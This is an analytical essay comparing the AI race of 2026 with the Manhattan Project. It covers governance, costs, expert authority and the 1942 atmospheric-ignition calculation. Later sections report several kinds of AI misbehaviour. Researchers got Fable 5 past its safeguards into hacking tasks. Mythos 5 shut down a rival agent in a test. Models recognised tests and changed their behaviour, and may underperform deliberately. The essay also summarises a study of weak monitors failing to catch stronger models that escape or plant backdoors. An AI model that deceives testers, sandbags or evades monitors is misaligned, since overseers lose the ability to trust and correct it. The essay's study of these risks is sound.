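Peggy Noonan objects that the comparison hides who was in charge, a difference she thinks makes the two undertakings "polar opposites". In an October 2026 column that Mint carried, she argued that the US government began the atomic bomb project, oversaw it, understood the science and controlled nuclear technology afterwards. Private companies, she said, started, funded and carried out the search for AI, and nobody responsible for the public's safety supervised them.

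Noonan also answers opponents of regulation who point out that the Trinity test did not set fire to the atmosphere. She writes that only a few of the project's scientists feared it would, and that they were all trying to end a war in which an invasion of Japan could have meant millions of casualties. By contrast, she says, all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may bring physical disaster, and no war requires them to hurry. "All" is an exaggeration, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed such fears for years. But she is right that Trinity is a poor precedent for opponents of regulation to cite, because the physicists had a calculation to rely on and AI developers have nothing like it.

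Noonan concludes that the public is letting AI's inventors see themselves as Oppenheimer when "They're Dr. Frankenstein". Her main example is Sam Altman, whom she describes as a businessman, not a scientist. When *Vanity Fair* asked him whether he would press a red button that paused OpenAI and all its competitors, he answered that "we'll need things like antitrust exemptions" first. Noonan took this as proof that he is a "lawyered-up billionaire" and not a visionary. That is a little unfair, because rival companies that agree to hold back a product may well break competition law, and somebody would have to settle that before an industry-wide pause. A better test of Altman's sincerity is whether he lobbies for the exemption.

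Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, is more bothered by the money. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from a venture capital firm and start selling nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. His complaint is that a few companies are collecting enormous gains while the public carries the risk. He finds it obnoxious that AI's founders became worried only after their shares had made them billionaires.

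The timing is wrong in at least one important case. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That early warning hardly excuses him, since he built the company anyway. Galloway doesn't want AI stopped, and he thinks the choice is about how to proceed. He praises a system at the Cleveland Clinic that helped cut sepsis deaths there by 41 percent.

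Gorcenski made an early version of these complaints in *Oppenheimer and AI*, the day after Nolan's film opened. She wrote that the Jewish scientists on the Manhattan Project surely knew what they were building and why, whereas AI researchers are "motivated by greed". Greed is a poor description of someone like Coxon, who quit. But Gorcenski had also often heard people who build weapons recite Oppenheimer's line about Death, the destroyer of worlds, and she summed up their attitude as "Oppenheimer felt bad so we don't have to". The comparison flatters AI executives in a similar way, because accepting it gives them a reputation for having a conscience without requiring them to act on it.

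### A story that ended well

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison is too comforting. He argued in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026 that the AI race is not a rerun of the Manhattan Project, and expanded on this the next day. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who use historical analogies often start out uncertain and turn to history for a story with a reassuring ending, which they usually leave unspoken. In his examples, fascism lost, and the West managed the nuclear arms race and won the Cold War. He doubts that anyone would use these stories so lightly if they ended in nightmares, and he notes that people mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima. He accepts that a consoling story can help to rally people, but worries that it also hides how new the situation is.

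In Tooze's view, the political economy is new. He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive the world of AI, which is not one of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". In the newspaper column, he adds that AI's leading figures are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, while those of the arms race were scientists, soldiers and officials. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, whereas AI came out of Silicon Valley after much research funding had moved from the public sector to the private. The technology companies first paid for AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race got more expensive.

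Tooze offers no evidence that listeners feel consoled. His description fits the Energy Department's confident posts about the next Manhattan Project, but it is a poor fit for Bill Joy and Senator Markey, who both brought up the bomb to alarm people.

The argument about money is stronger, though one of his own figures weakens the contrast. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who were profiting from the fear of annihilation long before OpenAI and tried to keep Washington on alert so that the money would keep coming. But the contractors built what the government ordered, whereas AI companies choose what to build.

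Tooze distrusts analogies, but he offers three of his own, all from films. He suggests imagining *Dr Strangelove* mixed with Gordon Gekko, the financier in *Wall Street* who thinks greed is good, and a dash of *The Big Short*. These are still analogies, though nobody knows how such a mixture would end.

### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the authority given to AI insiders. In *Prospect* he finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off the alarm of September 2026. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked why Coxon's opinion, or Evan Hubinger's, should settle anything, and that they instead assumed the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god."

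Ball blames a myth, cultivated by the technology companies, in which super-smart men make things that no one else can understand. In this myth, the danger is something to boast about, because only a special kind of genius could have made something so deadly. If people also believe that technical progress is a law of nature, they can do little except listen to the geniuses.

Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says reporters believe people from the industry whether they promise utopia or doom, and either ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' growing power. Ball stresses harms that people can already see, including lost jobs, stolen intellectual property and disinformation. He quotes the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's warning that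 people who write rules for "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies.

Ball's target is wider than Oppenheimer, but his argument explains much of the comparison's appeal, because Los Alamos is the best-known case of brilliant men making something terrible. That picture comes partly from censorship. Wellerstein points out that the government's official 1945 account of the bomb concentrated on physics largely because the physics was not very secret. The official accounts left out, without saying so, the hard parts, which were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants. So people who picture AI as the work of a few geniuses, by analogy with the bomb, are copying a version of the bomb's history that was already misleading.

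Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. This goes too far, because a researcher inside Anthropic knows more than almost anyone about what the newest models do in tests and how carefully the company behaves, though not about how governments will react. Nor does the researcher have any special right to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. Much of Coxon's thread was inside testimony about what his colleagues believed and why they carried on. Journalists should have separated it from his forecast, but they would have been wrong to ignore it, since insiders are sometimes almost the only people who can warn the public, as they were with the bomb in the summer of 1945.

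Ball also says that AI's real successes have come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That no longer describes the field, since in June 2026 the US government was worried enough about a general-purpose model to order it offline.

### Five differences, seven years later

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina argued against the comparison. They suspected that people who call for a new Manhattan Project want to borrow the authority of the original's success. They listed the conditions that had made that success possible and argued that AI had none of them. Some of the differences they identified have held up better than others.

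| The bomb | AI in 2019, according to Martin and Halina | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists had done the basic science before 1942 | Nobody understood the principles of intelligence | Still true, but companies have got a long way without understanding them |
| The goal was clear, and Trinity proved success | No agreed goal or test | Still no agreed test |
| The army gathered the experts to work on one goal | Companies with different incentives employed them | Still true |
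| The state spent on a scale possible only in wartime | No AI project came near it | No longer true |
| Fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work | No fear on that scale | Disputed, since some people now cite China |

On the first row, Martin and Halina reasoned that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in a field whose principles nobody knew. Investors took that risk anyway and got far more capable systems. Martin and Halina also exaggerate how settled the physics was, since fission had been discovered less than four years before Groves took over.

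They do accept one similarity, that success should include managing the technology as well as making it work. The Manhattan Project's record is doubtful by that standard.

Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI to the electrical grid instead. Private companies started the grid, it grew piecemeal, people quarrelled over who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. This is a good match for a general-purpose technology in private hands. It is also a dull comparison, which they think would help. But dull comparisons can flatter AI companies too. Altman has himself compared AI to electricity, though he would probably be less keen to extend the comparison to a public commission setting his company's prices.

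### State and private control in 1942 and 2026

Noonan's contrast between a public bomb and private AI is accurate about ownership and command, though not about who employed the workers. The army owned the Manhattan Project's plants and everything they produced, and it alone decided what to make. But private companies ran most of the plants. DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and operated the reactors at Hanford. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War for its profits from explosives, so this time it asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated the two largest plants at Oak Ridge.

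Her argument is weaker when she suggests that the wartime government supervised the bomb on the people's behalf. Wellerstein's Federation of American Scientists essay describes how little supervision there was. Vannevar Bush, the official in charge of wartime science, told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the spending before a congressional committee. Officials sent away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House before he gave in. Fewer than a dozen people discussed how to use the weapon, and the public had no means of influencing what the government did with it.

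The government was also no longer leaving AI alone by the time Noonan wrote. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a framework under which companies could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 model and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it should have refused. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

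Anthropic restored Fable 5 nineteen days after the order. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. OpenAI evidently learned from Anthropic's case. On 26 June it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and about two weeks later the administration allowed a broad launch.

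The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, although the June order explicitly denied creating any licensing requirement. The centre is a persistent critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to its right, agreed. It called the scheme a "de facto involuntary" system of approval in the same month. The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in Lawfare, noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

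Washington can now delay a model's release or have it withdrawn, a large power that Noonan overlooked. It still doesn't own the models, direct the research or decide what a company trains next. *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, points out that any agency supervising the companies will also depend on what they choose to tell it. The new system resembles the Manhattan Project mostly in its secrecy and lack of congressional involvement, which were the worst things about the original.

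### What the bomb cost and what AI costs

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, which most writers round to $2 billion. Estimates of that cost in today's money range from about $28 billion to about $37 billion.

- Rounding $1.89 billion up to $2 billion adds 6 percent before anyone has adjusted anything.
- Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 1940 and 1945, so the answer depends on the year from which the calculation starts. Hutcheson (2010), in *Has EUV development cost more than the Manhattan Project?*, treats all the money as 1940 dollars, although the government spent nearly all of it from 1942 onwards.
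- "Today" keeps moving. Martin and Halina's figure of $30 billion dates from 2019, and prices have risen by more than a quarter since then.
- Writers use different indexes. Wellerstein adjusted for the wages of production workers, because most of the spending went on construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Consumer prices would have given him about $24 billion.

La Nación puts the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost at $36 billion and compares it with the $660 billion to $725 billion that the largest American cloud and AI companies have committed to invest in 2026. The midpoint of that range is $692.5 billion, or $1.9 billion a day, which would match the project's cost every 19 days. The disagreement over inflation makes little difference to this result, since a cost of $28 billion would give 15 days and $37 billion about 20.

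The choice between adjusting for inflation and comparing with national output matters far more. An inflation adjustment shows what the money would buy now, but the economy has grown much faster than prices. A project's share of national output is a better measure of how much of a country's effort it took.

| | Manhattan Project | AI |
|---|---|---|
| In today's prices | about $36 billion in total | $660–725 billion in 2026 alone |
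| Average share of US output | 0.18% a year, 1942–46 | 3.6% a year, 2025–32 (projected) |
| Share in a single year | 0.4% at the peak | about 2.3% in 2026 |

The average for the bomb comes from Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*, and the peak from Berg and Ho. The AI projection is from the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, who expects $10.3 trillion of investment in data centres and related infrastructure over eight years. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, relays a news report of this projection, which adds that the American economy has never depended so much on the build-out of a single industry. The 2.3 percent is the midpoint of La Nación's range divided by an economy of about $30.5 trillion, the size implied by Berg and Ho's figures. It is slightly too high because the companies build some of their data centres abroad.

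Five years at 0.18 percent add up to 0.9 percent of one year's output, or about $275 billion at today's size. Measured that way, the companies spend one Manhattan Project about every 145 days. Nearly five months is a lot longer than 19 days, but it is still an astonishing rate. (Hutcheson got a similar figure, $281 billion, for the much smaller economy of 2010. He was again counting from 1940, when the American economy was less than half its size in 1944.)

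These sums reverse one of the five differences Martin and Halina listed in 2019, that no AI project came near the bomb's budget. They don't make AI a larger Manhattan Project, because La Nación's total covers several rivals that duplicate each other's work and includes ordinary cloud computing. Cost alone also doesn't explain why people call for a new Manhattan Project, since the B-29 bomber cost one and a half times as much as the bomb, according to We Are The Mighty's *This WWII aviation program was more expensive than the Manhattan Project*.

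### Why stopping would cost more now

Tooze also concludes from the way companies pay for AI that the US economy depends on the AI boom. He quotes a colleague, Esteban Actis, who wrote that halting the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have noticeably affected the US economy, but that the economy would collapse if the AI boom stopped in 2026.

The contrast is sound, though "collapse" may be too strong a word. The Treasury paid for the bomb in secret. Nobody owned shares in the project or had lent it money in the hope that it would work. If Roosevelt had cancelled it, DuPont would have recovered its costs, and other war factories, which were short of labour and steel, would have taken the workers and materials.

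Shares in AI companies and their suppliers, by contrast, are worth what investors expect those firms to earn. La Nación puts the value of Nvidia, which makes the chips, at $5.5 trillion. Most of that depends on customers ordering more chips every year, and a halt would end the orders. Companies that borrowed to build data centres would still owe the money, and the weaker ones might be unable to repay it. Construction firms and equipment makers would lose work projected to average 3.6 percent of national output. Millions of people who hold these shares through their pensions would feel poorer and spend less.

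The damage would depend on exactly what stopped. A ban on training more powerful systems would still let companies sell the ones they have, which need plenty of chips to run. A slowdown that investors saw coming would hurt less than a sudden order. But share prices already reflect expectations of better models, so even a narrow ban would be expensive.

None of this is a reason to continue if the danger is serious enough, because people recover from a stock market crash. But it gives everyone who has to judge the danger, including the government, a financial reason to judge it small. Oppenheimer had no such reason, since he drew a salary from the University of California. Wartime officials felt a different pressure not to stop. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the head of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed there would be a relentless investigation into where the money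 had gone.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

The most hostile version of the charge is that the companies warn about extinction to sell AI, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Tooze reports that as soon as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace, they were also suspected of spreading panic to get regulations that would protect a fragile monopoly. Vice President JD Vance evidently suspected something similar. He called it a Trojan horse when companies beg the government to regulate them, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

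The comparison can also help AI companies without frightening anyone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the comparison makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic, like an attempt to block the Manhattan Project itself.

La Nación makes the marketing charge by comparing two documents. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned Truman not to drop the bomb on cities without a warning. The petition was held up in the chain of command, and the public did not see it until 1961. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the government to build the technical means to slow down automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The newspaper concludes that calling for restraint, a betrayal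 in the Second World War, is now corporate marketing.

A statement isn't insincere just because its authors were free to publish it. But the newspaper is right that the signers risked little, at least at Anthropic, where agreeing with the chief executive in public doesn't endanger anyone's job.

The best reply to the charge comes from people who gave something up to make their warnings. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", as quoted in Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, and his statement is more credible because he had also given up his job. Hinton and Joe Benton left their companies too. Drake Thomas's offer to give up his Anthropic shares is weaker evidence, because nobody can accept it. Resigning over a danger shows that people believe in it, but they may still be mistaken, as Szilard was about the German bomb he sincerely feared.

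Executives' motives are harder to judge. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed within an hour. Delaying new models would cost companies revenue, but if they all slowed down together, the leading companies would keep their lead and might lose little. Amodei also promised independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, comparable to its employees' access. This promise is better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic can keep it whether or not other companies act, and the auditors may find something embarrassing.

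The shutdown of Fable 5 poses a problem for both sides of this argument. The Center for American Progress traces the government's intervention back to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. If the announcement was advertising, it helped bring about an order that took the company's best products off the market. After the order, Anthropic said that what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do was routine for network defenders, and that other companies' models could already do it. Both statements may be true, since they were about different models, but a company has an obvious reason to stress a model's power at launch and play it down when a regulator intervenes.

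## Whether the dangers are alike

A company may have selfish reasons for warning people about its own product and still be right. The motives of AI executives therefore cannot show whether AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons. That depends on the two technologies, which differ in most of the ways that shaped how people handled the bomb.

### One use or thousands

Critics of the comparison often object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon like the bomb. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews said that nuclear fission changed how people get energy and not much else. He thought AI's wider reach would make it harder to regulate, because people are reluctant to hold back something so useful.

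He was probably right. Governments can forbid private citizens to own plutonium and few people object, but a similar ban on AI would take away a tool that programmers, doctors and students use. This difference also makes "arms race" a poor name for the whole competition in AI. Hatz found that scholars who study the nuclear analogy tend to reject the phrase for this reason, though they worry about arms races in military AI.

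AI's many uses add to the ways it could do harm. For example, a system that could do most of a laboratory's intellectual work could do it for people who want to make a new disease. The range of uses is therefore no evidence that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons, but it also doesn't show how bad the harm would be. A hydrogen bomb destroys a city directly, through blast and fire. AI has to work through something else, such as a pathogen, a computer network or a person who follows its advice, and any of these can fail, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should be able to explain the steps that would lead to it.

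### Uranium and software

The shortage of fissile material limited what anyone could do with the idea of a bomb. A second bomb needs as much uranium or plutonium as the first, the plants that make it are hard to hide, and the material gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. An AI model is expensive to train, but anyone with the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

Researchers who want a physical bottleneck for AI have settled on chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz reports that the researchers who developed this idea see two limits to it. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. The release of trained weights also has no nuclear equivalent. Anyone who downloads the weights can get around chip controls, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

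Easy copying sometimes also helps the people trying to prevent harm. If defenders use an AI system to find a security flaw in a widely used program before attackers do, the program's makers can send a repair to every user within days. Nobody can do anything similar for a city under nuclear attack. Easy copying helps much less against an engineered disease, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

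### Who does the harm

Nuclear weapons have killed people in war only when somebody ordered their use. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, also died after accidents with the same ball of plutonium. People can use AI to do harm deliberately too, and they don't need to command an army to do it. But an AI system could also pursue a goal against its makers' wishes, which a bomb cannot do.

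Tests have provided some evidence of such behaviour. When Anthropic had several AI agents compete in a shared workspace, its Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The testers had created extreme conditions to bring out bad behaviour, so the result shows what the model can do under pressure rather than what it usually does.

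Researchers also disagree about how such systems would fail. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. As the problems got harder, the models' mistakes became less consistent from one attempt to the next. The researchers concluded that future AI was more likely to cause "industrial accidents" than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, the Chernobyl accident is a better nuclear comparison than the bombing of Hiroshima.

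Kinne reasonably objects that the study could measure mistakes only on tests with known answers, which are weak evidence about open-ended work. Even if most failures are scattered, a single case of a capable system competently pursuing a bad plan could do more damage than many muddled failures.

The Manhattan Project did face one danger of this kind, a catastrophe that nobody would have ordered.

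### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In July 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make light atomic nuclei fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the neighbouring nuclei until they fused too. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the feared result as a runaway reaction that would quickly consume the entire atmosphere. The theorists worried about the nitrogen that makes up most of the air and the hydrogen in the sea.

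Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's work in Chicago, about Teller's figures. Compton was horrified. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Back in Berkeley, Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars, checked the figures and soon found assumptions he could not accept.

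A nitrogen nucleus contains seven protons, so two such nuclei repel each other strongly, and only enormous heat can push them close enough to react. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated patch of air would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. Very hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off radiation, and the surrounding air is transparent enough to let that radiation escape. Bethe concluded that these losses would stop the reaction.

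Emil Konopinski later did the calculation more carefully at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602. The report dates from August 1946, though Hackaday and several other popular accounts place it about six months before the Trinity test. The people who approved the test relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

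Wherever Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked data, they chose to exaggerate the danger. They assumed that every reaction between two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), all of which stayed on the spot as heat. They also assumed that nuclei reacted practically whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (the barn is the unit physicists use for such areas). In experiments where neutrons and helium nuclei struck nitrogen, the target areas had peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

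Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the three physicists called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. They admitted that they found this disquieting. But 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding atomic bomb.

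A bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius to that temperature. Even if all the energy went into the air, which it would not, this would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms.

If somebody did build such a device, the large ball of hot air would lose still more energy, because the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy. This process is called inverse Compton scattering, the reverse of the effect that had won Arthur Compton his Nobel Prize.

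Konopinski and his co-authors concluded, without claiming certainty, that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread. They noted that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world's atmosphere. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they thought "further work on the subject highly desirable".

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and Buck reported that the calculation gave a figure slightly below that. "Three in a million" was Compton's limit for an acceptable risk, but people have since repeated it as the risk that the physicists calculated. LA-602 contains no such probability; it gives a ratio of energies.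 Bethe was still annoyed about this in 1976, when he wrote that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

Both sides of the AI debate now cite the episode. Opponents of regulation present it as an early example of an exotic fear that came to nothing, as Peggy Noonan reported in Mint. People who fear AI present it as an example of scientists doing the calculation before running the experiment. The first group is right that the alarm was false, but the physicists knew this only because some of them had taken it seriously and checked.

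A careful calculation can still be wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. It did react, and the force was 15 million tons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Konopinski had guarded against that kind of mistake by exaggerating everything he was unsure of.

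### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues want AI researchers to do a calculation of their own. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that superintelligent AI will escape human control, and describes a way to start estimating it.

Their method concerns one possible safeguard, in which people use a weaker AI system that they trust to supervise a stronger one that they don't. They treat this as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, and the Guard's chance of winning is

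p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where *H* is Houdini's score in the game and *G* is the Guard's. If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

A model's skill at a particular game need not match its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model to play badly until it was capable enough to understand the game, then improve steadily until it played perfectly. They tested this on a counting game, then had language models play four games that resemble real supervision. These are their estimates of how often supervision would succeed if Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

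| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other players who the secret killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

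The Guards can sometimes do better as a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the strongest model is 800 points ahead in general ability but only 400 ahead in the game, because hiding is much harder than detecting, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time. If skill in the game rises in step with general ability, two checks across half the distance succeed 50 percent of the time each, or 25 percent together, and four checks raise the total to 33 percent. When the game favours Houdini from the start, adding checks lowers the chance of success.

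The success rates suggest that supervision would fail 48 to 91 percent of the time. Tegmark told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that he had calculated about a 90 percent chance of losing control. The paper itself gives no value for the Compton constant, with good reason. The models had been told to misbehave, and in the wargame a language model narrated and decided whether the AI had escaped. The same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12 percent of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate, which suggests that the game partly measured what sort of story language models tend to write. In the programming game, more capable models planted more working backdoors but did not hide them any better.

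A more useful part of the paper is a formula for how long people could expect to keep control if they had to win the game again and again. With a chance of failure *p* each time and an interval τ between attempts, the time until control is as likely lost as kept is

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If developers took one such risk a year, the cumulative chance of failure would reach 50 percent after about six and a half years if each risk were 10 percent, about 69 years if it were 1 percent, and about 231,000 years if it were Compton's three in a million. Repeated risk mattered much less for atmospheric ignition, because a calculation that covered every temperature also covered the bombs that came after Trinity. An AI company has to assess the risk again with each new and more capable model.

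Engels and colleagues call the story about Compton apocryphal, although they name their constant after it. They also misprint the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is thirty in a million. But their model has more in common with LA-602 than with Compton's number, because both weigh two opposing quantities against each other. However, they had to fit lines to a few dozen matchups between existing AI models, and no law of nature requires the lines to continue.

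### What stands in for a calculation

AI companies publish their arguments in words, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues something its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. Its evidence comes from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the new models and its own tests. It grades each of these "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company also asked Claude, its own AI model, to review the argument.

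These may be sensible judgments, but ratings like "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" can't be multiplied to get a safety factor. ITmedia reports that Anthropic has also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk, from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess, published in October, was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of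 the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's other reviews support a similar conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In November, METR reviewed the August version with much better access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but that they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

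The physicists of 1946 were confident that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, for two reasons. The bombs they knew how to build were far too small to heat enough air, and the fire would go out even if somebody built a bigger one. METR's main reason for calling the risk low is like the first, and it weakens as models become more capable. AI researchers have no equivalent of the second, a reason that would hold however capable models became.

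Konopinski could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because he already had most of the theory he needed. He knew how hot electrons radiate, how strongly nuclei repel each other and how much energy a reaction could release. Where he didn't know a value, he could assume the worst that physics allowed and still get a reassuring answer. AI developers have no equivalent calculation because nobody has a theory that predicts what an AI system will try to do from how it was trained. The worst assumption about a system's intentions is that they are harmful and that the system hides them, and under that assumption the answer is not reassuring.

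Unlike nitrogen, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. More realistic tests would help, but testers would still need a way to tell whether the model had recognised them as tests.

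Without a calculation, people fall back on personal estimates, which vary widely. Engels and colleagues note that Yann LeCun puts the chance of losing control near zero, that Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton considers it the most likely outcome. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent and Geoffrey Irving's of about 50 percent, both from September 2026, fall within that range. Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions, since losing control need not mean extinction and the risk over ten years differs from the risk over a century.

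But the gap remains when everybody answers the same question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly changed their estimates. Teller and Bethe also disagreed in 1942, but they could settle their question by calculation.

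### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI are worthless as a guide to policy. In a 2024 essay they argued that forecasters can get a trustworthy probability from a record of similar events, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as physicists do, but that they have neither for extinction by AI. The estimates therefore rest on intuition, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason for a government to restrict anyone's freedom on that basis.

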